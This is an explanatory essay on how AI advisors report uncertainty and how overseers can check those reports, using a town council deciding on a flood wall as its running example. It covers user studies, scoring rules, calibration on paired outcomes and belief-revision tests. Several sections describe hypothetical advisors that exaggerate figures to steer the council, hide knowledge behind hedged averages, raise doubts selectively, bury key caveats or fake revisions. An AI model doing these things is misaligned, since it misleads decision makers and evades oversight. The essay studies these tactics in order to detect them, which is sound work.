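The band also reduced the staff's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they did, so it's unclear whether the drop was useful. The result comes from one hospital and one kind of chart, and the researchers cite earlier studies in which people understood such bands without explanation. They also cite a skin cancer study in which stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases", helped people decide when to rely on the AI.

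### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An AI's answer can also affect whether people decide at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

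In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

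Money helped only a little. In the third experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These reminders of the cost appeared with every question:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

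With money at stake, people who could consult the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people who couldn't lost less than 3. Someone who always declined would have lost nothing. The results were similar in the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

This is surprising because, as Marcoccia and colleagues note, people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. Here, some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

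The AI's advice in this study came without any statement of uncertainty, so the results don't show whether adding "I'm only 30% sure" would have led more people to decline. They also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case answering more often would be sensible. Newer models often answered most of these questions correctly.

It is often reasonable for a council to say "We don't know yet." If an AI advisor gives a date for an old dam without mentioning any doubt, the council may stop discussing the question, when further discussion would have led someone to check the archive.

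### The cost of detail

Every distinction in a report takes some effort to learn. Friedman and colleagues count 34 probability terms in the Defense Intelligence Agency's guidelines, all of which analysts and readers would have to memorise. People who use a system every day may have time to learn its terms. One participant in the nursing study felt more confident by the third attempt. A council that decides about a flood wall once in fifty years won't get that practice, so the report it receives has to make sense on first reading.

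Extra text also takes attention away from other material. In the nursing study, eye tracking showed that when the AI added short reasons to its suggested shift changes, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the 6 suggestions with or without the reasons. They liked the reasons, but the researchers suspect that reading them was reassuring and partly replaced participants' own checking. Councillors who read a page about the advisor's doubts may likewise spend less time on the river records.

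Readers also tend to merge separate labels into one impression of how good the advice is. Participants in the house-price experiments did this with "data" and "knowledge" uncertainty, and the readers who inferred scientific disagreement from the word "unlikely" did something similar. Suppose the advisor on the flood wall reports a 25% chance of a flood and adds that the evidence is limited. A councillor might cut the estimate by a quarter, to about 19%, which is just below the break-even probability, and vote against the wall. That would be a mistake, because limited evidence is no reason to lower the estimate when the true risk could just as well be higher.

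One shift planner asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was especially uncertain. The advisor could itself suggest what to do about uncertainty, by naming the survey that would help instead of only calling the evidence "limited".

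## How an advisor's uncertainty reports can be checked

The council needs a reason to believe the advisor's 25%, even if the advisor states it clearly. A long record of reports and outcomes can provide one, but some parts of an uncertainty report are much easier to check against such a record than others.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better. An advisor that reports 25% scores 0.75² = 0.5625 if the river floods and 0.25² = 0.0625 if it doesn't. If it believes its own figure, it expects an average penalty of

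0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

If the advisor reports 40% instead of the honest 25%, to frighten the council into building, its expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.21. Any false figure has a higher expected penalty than the honest one, by the square of the difference between the two figures, here 0.15² = 0.0225. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other, and merely proper if other reports may tie with it but never beat it.

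Some rules that look sensible fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an advisor that believed the chance of a flood was 25% would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 25% and only 0.25 for reporting 0%, so it would do best to report that the river had no chance of flooding.

The Brier score reliably favors the honest advisor only over many forecasts, because the advisor that exaggerated the risk scores better whenever the river floods. After about 130 forecasts like this one, the honest advisor's expected lead is twice the size of the random variation in that lead.

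### What single outcomes can't show

Suppose two advisors both report 25%. The "sure" advisor is certain that the chance is 25%. The "split" advisor thinks it is either 5% or 45%, each equally likely. The council wants to know which advisor it has, because a study might help the split one.

A developer can't design a scoring rule that makes honestly reporting this difference the only best choice for both advisors. A scoring rule gives each possible report one penalty if there is a flood and another if there isn't. Both advisors expect a flood with a probability of 25%, so they expect the same average penalty from any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

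Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reached this conclusion with a longer argument. They considered penalties that change smoothly with the report and are lower whenever the report's average favoured what happened, and penalties that are sometimes lower for a report whose average was further from the outcome, with an extra condition on how the penalty treats different outcomes. They admit that these cases don't cover every possible rule, but the short argument above covers every strictly proper one. The Brier score of the average is still proper in the weaker sense, although their theorem seems to exclude it. It gives the advisor no reason to report its spread either truthfully or falsely.

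Developers have trained systems with penalties of both types. Bengs and colleagues find that the first type encourages overly narrow spreads and the second overly wide ones. The width a council sees may therefore depend partly on a setting the developer chose.

Single outcomes allow a more limited check. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves that if an advisor is calibrated for every spread it reports, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond the average. Floods should therefore follow 25% of the "25%, good evidence" reports and also 25% of the "25%, limited evidence" reports. If they follow 35% of the second group, the advisor is underestimating the risk when its evidence is limited, and an overall calibration figure could fail to show this. But an advisor that assigned its evidence labels at random would also pass this check.

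### Scoring a range

A range such as 5–30% is just as hard to score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that the philosopher James Joyce can't consistently defend imprecise beliefs and also judge whether beliefs are rational by how close they are to the truth.

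*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a related result for scoring rules under which an honest range must do at least as well as any other report, whichever probability in the range is correct. For example, if an advisor believes the probability is exactly 17.5%, the rule must give "17.5%" a better expected score than "5–30%". If the advisor instead believes the probability is between 5% and 30%, the rule must give "5–30%" an expected score at least as good as that of "17.5%" at every probability in the range, including 17.5%. The two requirements contradict each other at 17.5%, so no rule can satisfy both.

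Singh and colleagues get round this problem by involving the decision maker, who announces several methods for turning a range into a choice and picks one at random after receiving the report. Any single method the council announced in advance would leave part of the report unchecked. For example, 5–30% and 10–25% get the same score under the midpoint rule, and only the top of the range matters under the worst-case rule for the wall.

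For example, the council could pick a random point between the two ends of the range and give that point a Brier score. An advisor that believes 5–30% but reports 15–20% would expect to lose 0.01 when the draw falls at either end, because each reported end is 10 points from the one it believes. Rewarding the advisor with a share in the results of the wall decision wouldn't work, because the council would build the wall whether the advisor reported 25% or 45%.

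The proof assumes that the advisor estimates its expected penalty using the same draw, so that it assumes a 30% chance of flooding when the draw falls at the top of its "5–30%" range. Training on real outcomes doesn't teach an AI to do this. If floods follow 17.5% of its "5–30%" reports, the AI could lower its average penalty by about 0.005 by always reporting 17.5% instead, so training on these scores would gradually teach it to stop reporting ranges. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

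### Pairs of cases

Two outcomes can reveal what one can't, if they share the same underlying rate. Suppose the city has two pumps of the same model in separate stations. The sure advisor knows that this model fails in 25% of seasons. The split advisor thinks the rate is 5% if the seals are sound and 45% if they are faulty, and can't tell which. Over many such pairs, the results should differ:

| Result | Sure advisor | Split advisor |
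|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 6.25% | 10.25% |
| One pump fails | 37.5% | 29.5% |
| Neither fails | 56.25% | 60.25% |

For the sure advisor, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.25², or 0.0625. For the split advisor, it is the average of 0.05² and 0.45², or 0.1025. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the split advisor's two figures, a standard measure of their spread.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train AI models to predict pairs of answers to the same question, letting the model see one answer while it predicts the other. Seeing one answer helps only if the model doesn't already know the underlying rate. If the split advisor learns that one pump has failed, it raises its estimate for the other from 25% to 41%, while the sure advisor stays at 25%. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs also correctly reports how much the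 true probabilities vary among cases it can't tell apart. On ambiguous images labelled by several people, their method estimated this variation better than the existing methods they tried.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to more than two outcomes per case. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous even to doctors, or it may be clear to a doctor but not to the model. Getting opinions from two independent doctors on each of many X-rays can separate these explanations, because doctors will often disagree about ambiguous images and agree about clear ones. Two opinions per image give only the average and the variance, so measuring finer details of the spread requires more opinions per image.

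An overseer would need about 150 pairs of pumps for the difference in double failures to be twice the expected random error. The two outcomes must also be independent once the failure rate is known. If one power cut can stop both pumps, they will often fail together even when everyone knows the rate, and an overseer could mistake these joint failures for a sign of missing knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues also acknowledge that some outcomes, such as a particular patient's, occur only once. This spring's flood is also a single event, so pairs are better for checking what the advisor reports about pumps, gates and photographs of cracks than what it reports about the river.

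### Later revisions

An advisor's later estimates can help check its uncertainty report, even for an event that happens only once. If the split advisor has described its doubt correctly, a study that settles the question will move its estimate to 5% or 45%, while the sure advisor's estimate should stay the same.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) bases a test on such changes. It measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.1875 for a probability of 25%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in an estimate. For anyone who updates rationally, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. After the study, the split advisor's estimate moves from 25% to either 5% or 45%, so the movement is 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. The uncertainty is then 0.0475 at 5% or 0.2475 at 45%. The average is 0.1475, which is also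 0.04 below the original 0.1875.

An earlier version, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives an example that also starts at 25%. Someone estimates the chance of two heads while watching two coin tosses. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to 0%. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss. The average movement is 0.1875, and it should be the same for anyone who starts at 25% and eventually learns the answer. The sure and split advisors therefore differ only in when their estimates move. The split advisor makes 0.04 of its expected 0.1875 of movement when the study arrives, while the sure advisor makes all of it later.

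Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices in a large sports betting market nearly passed the test after the researchers removed the fastest changes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports another experiment, which found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An advisor with both habits might pass the test on average, so an overseer should check its responses to minor news and to major surveys separately.

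Some developers already record the estimates needed for such checks. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* logged an AI's probabilities as it researched 229 questions from one forecasting benchmark (2026). The AI's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, with little change over the last quarter of the research.

A related test checks whether an advisor's current estimate predicts the direction of its next change, which shouldn't happen if the advisor updates rationally. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that older language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 did poorly on this test. As they reasoned, they tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The models that did this more also made less accurate forecasts.

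He and colleagues had another AI judge how strongly each model believed its answer, and its ratings contain errors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy estimates of belief distort both tests. If an advisor's answer typically varies by 5 points each time it is asked, each revision adds about 0.005 to its movement, and eight revisions would add 0.04, as much as the study does. Augenblick and Rabin argue that random error this large may itself be a fault worth detecting, which seems right for an advisor that reported 25% but could easily have reported 19%.

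An advisor can pass the movement test and still be wrong about the study. If it had announced a move of 20 points and moved only 10, its movement and its fall in uncertainty would still match, at 0.01 each. The overseer must also compare the announced movement with the actual movement.

The sure advisor could also fake the expected revisions by jumping to 5% or 45% at random after each study. This would show up once the forecasts were scored against outcomes, because its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.1875 to 0.2275, whereas the split advisor's would improve to 0.1475. Scoring the later forecasts in the ordinary way can therefore help check what the advisor said earlier about its own doubt. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts when expertise is the ability to acquire information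 and refine beliefs.

### Counting surprises

A catch-all figure, the probability an advisor reserves for causes it hasn't listed, is easier to check than a spread because an overseer can compare it with how often unlisted causes occur. If an advisor reserves 6% in each of 200 incidents, anything from 5 to 19 incidents with unlisted causes would be consistent with that figure. An overseer can therefore use the count to detect a badly wrong figure, but not to distinguish 5% from 7%.

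An advisor could improve its record by listing a vague cause such as "mechanical failure", because vague categories hide surprises here as they do in the Good–Turing estimate. Somebody other than the advisor should therefore decide which causes were on the list, using wording that the advisor can't change afterwards.

### Misleading without a false number

An advisor can also mislead the council while giving only honest numbers, most simply by writing something that can't turn out wrong, such as "a flood remains possible". *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) notes that research on forecasting is effectively limited to clearly defined events with numerical probabilities, and uses inferred probabilities to assess vaguer forecasts. But the readers of Kent's "serious possibility" would have inferred very different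 figures, so such a score depends partly on who infers them. A simpler remedy is to require every forecast to include a number, an event and a date.

An advisor can also hedge when it reports numbers. Suppose it knows which towns have a 5% flood risk and which have 45%, but reports 25% for all of them to avoid blame. If there are equal numbers of each, its reports will still be calibrated, but its average Brier score will be 0.1875 instead of the 0.1475 it would have got by reporting the risks it knew. An overseer who sees only the 0.1875 can't tell whether the advisor is hiding what it knows or floods are hard to predict. The overseer needs a comparison, such as the score of another advisor with the same evidence.

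Selective doubt is harder to catch. An advisor that favours the wall could write a page of true statements about the weaknesses of doing without one, such as the short river records and the untested evacuation plan, and never mention that the wall might fail. Counting the caveats for each option wouldn't show whether the advisor was being selective, because a good advisor would also have fewer doubts about the option it recommends.

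A better test is to give fresh copies of the AI the same evidence and change only which option the council seems to prefer. If the copies report more doubts about whichever option the council seems to dislike, the advisor is probably telling the council what it wants to hear. This test won't reveal the advisor's own preferences. To check for those, the overseer could ask a separate copy to find the weaknesses of each option, then see which weaknesses the original report left out.

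Revisions may also reveal a bias. Augenblick and Rabin mention that other versions of their test would better detect beliefs that drift towards a known favourite. Suppose an overseer suspects that an advisor is biased towards building flood walls. If it is unbiased, its flood estimates should rise about as much as they fall. If revisions are typically 20 points, an average rise of 4 points over 100 independent revisions would be twice the expected random error. The overseer would then have good reason to look at how the advisor chooses its evidence.

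An advisor can also bury the important point, for example by listing thirty honest caveats and putting the old dam twenty-seventh. An overseer can test for this by giving a few readers ten minutes with the report and then asking them what could reverse the decision. The overseer can also work out which caveats could move the estimate across the break-even probability of 20%, and check whether the report lists those first.

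### What an overseer can detect

A council may only ever see a few of these reports, so an overseer with access to thousands, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, has to run most of the statistical checks. The overseer needs dated copies of every report and revision, because a developer that chooses which reports to hand over can leave out the failures.

An average score can still hide an error in the case that matters most. If an advisor reports 40% instead of 25% once in 1,000 forecasts, its average Brier score rises by only about 0.00002. An advisor that misled people only about their most important decisions would still have an excellent average score. Someone therefore has to read individual reports, especially those with high stakes, and judge whether the evidence supports them.

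People don't grade analytic reports very consistently. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had fifteen raters grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. Even after training, individual grades had poor reliability, so a report's grade depended heavily on who read it. Grades averaged over groups of raters had good to excellent reliability. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report, and expect real problems to be harder to grade than hypothetical ones.

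Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If a single grade has a reliability of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard formula gives 0.67 for the average of three independent raters and 0.86 for nine. But raters can all be wrong in the same way, and if nobody tells them about the dam, they may all give top marks to a report that omits it.

Raters may all miss the same fault, particularly if they are copies of the same AI, since they probably share blind spots. An overseer can measure what raters miss by planting faults in some reports, such as a missing cause of flooding or a page of doubts about only one option. If the raters find 12 of 20 planted faults, they probably miss a substantial share of similar real ones too.
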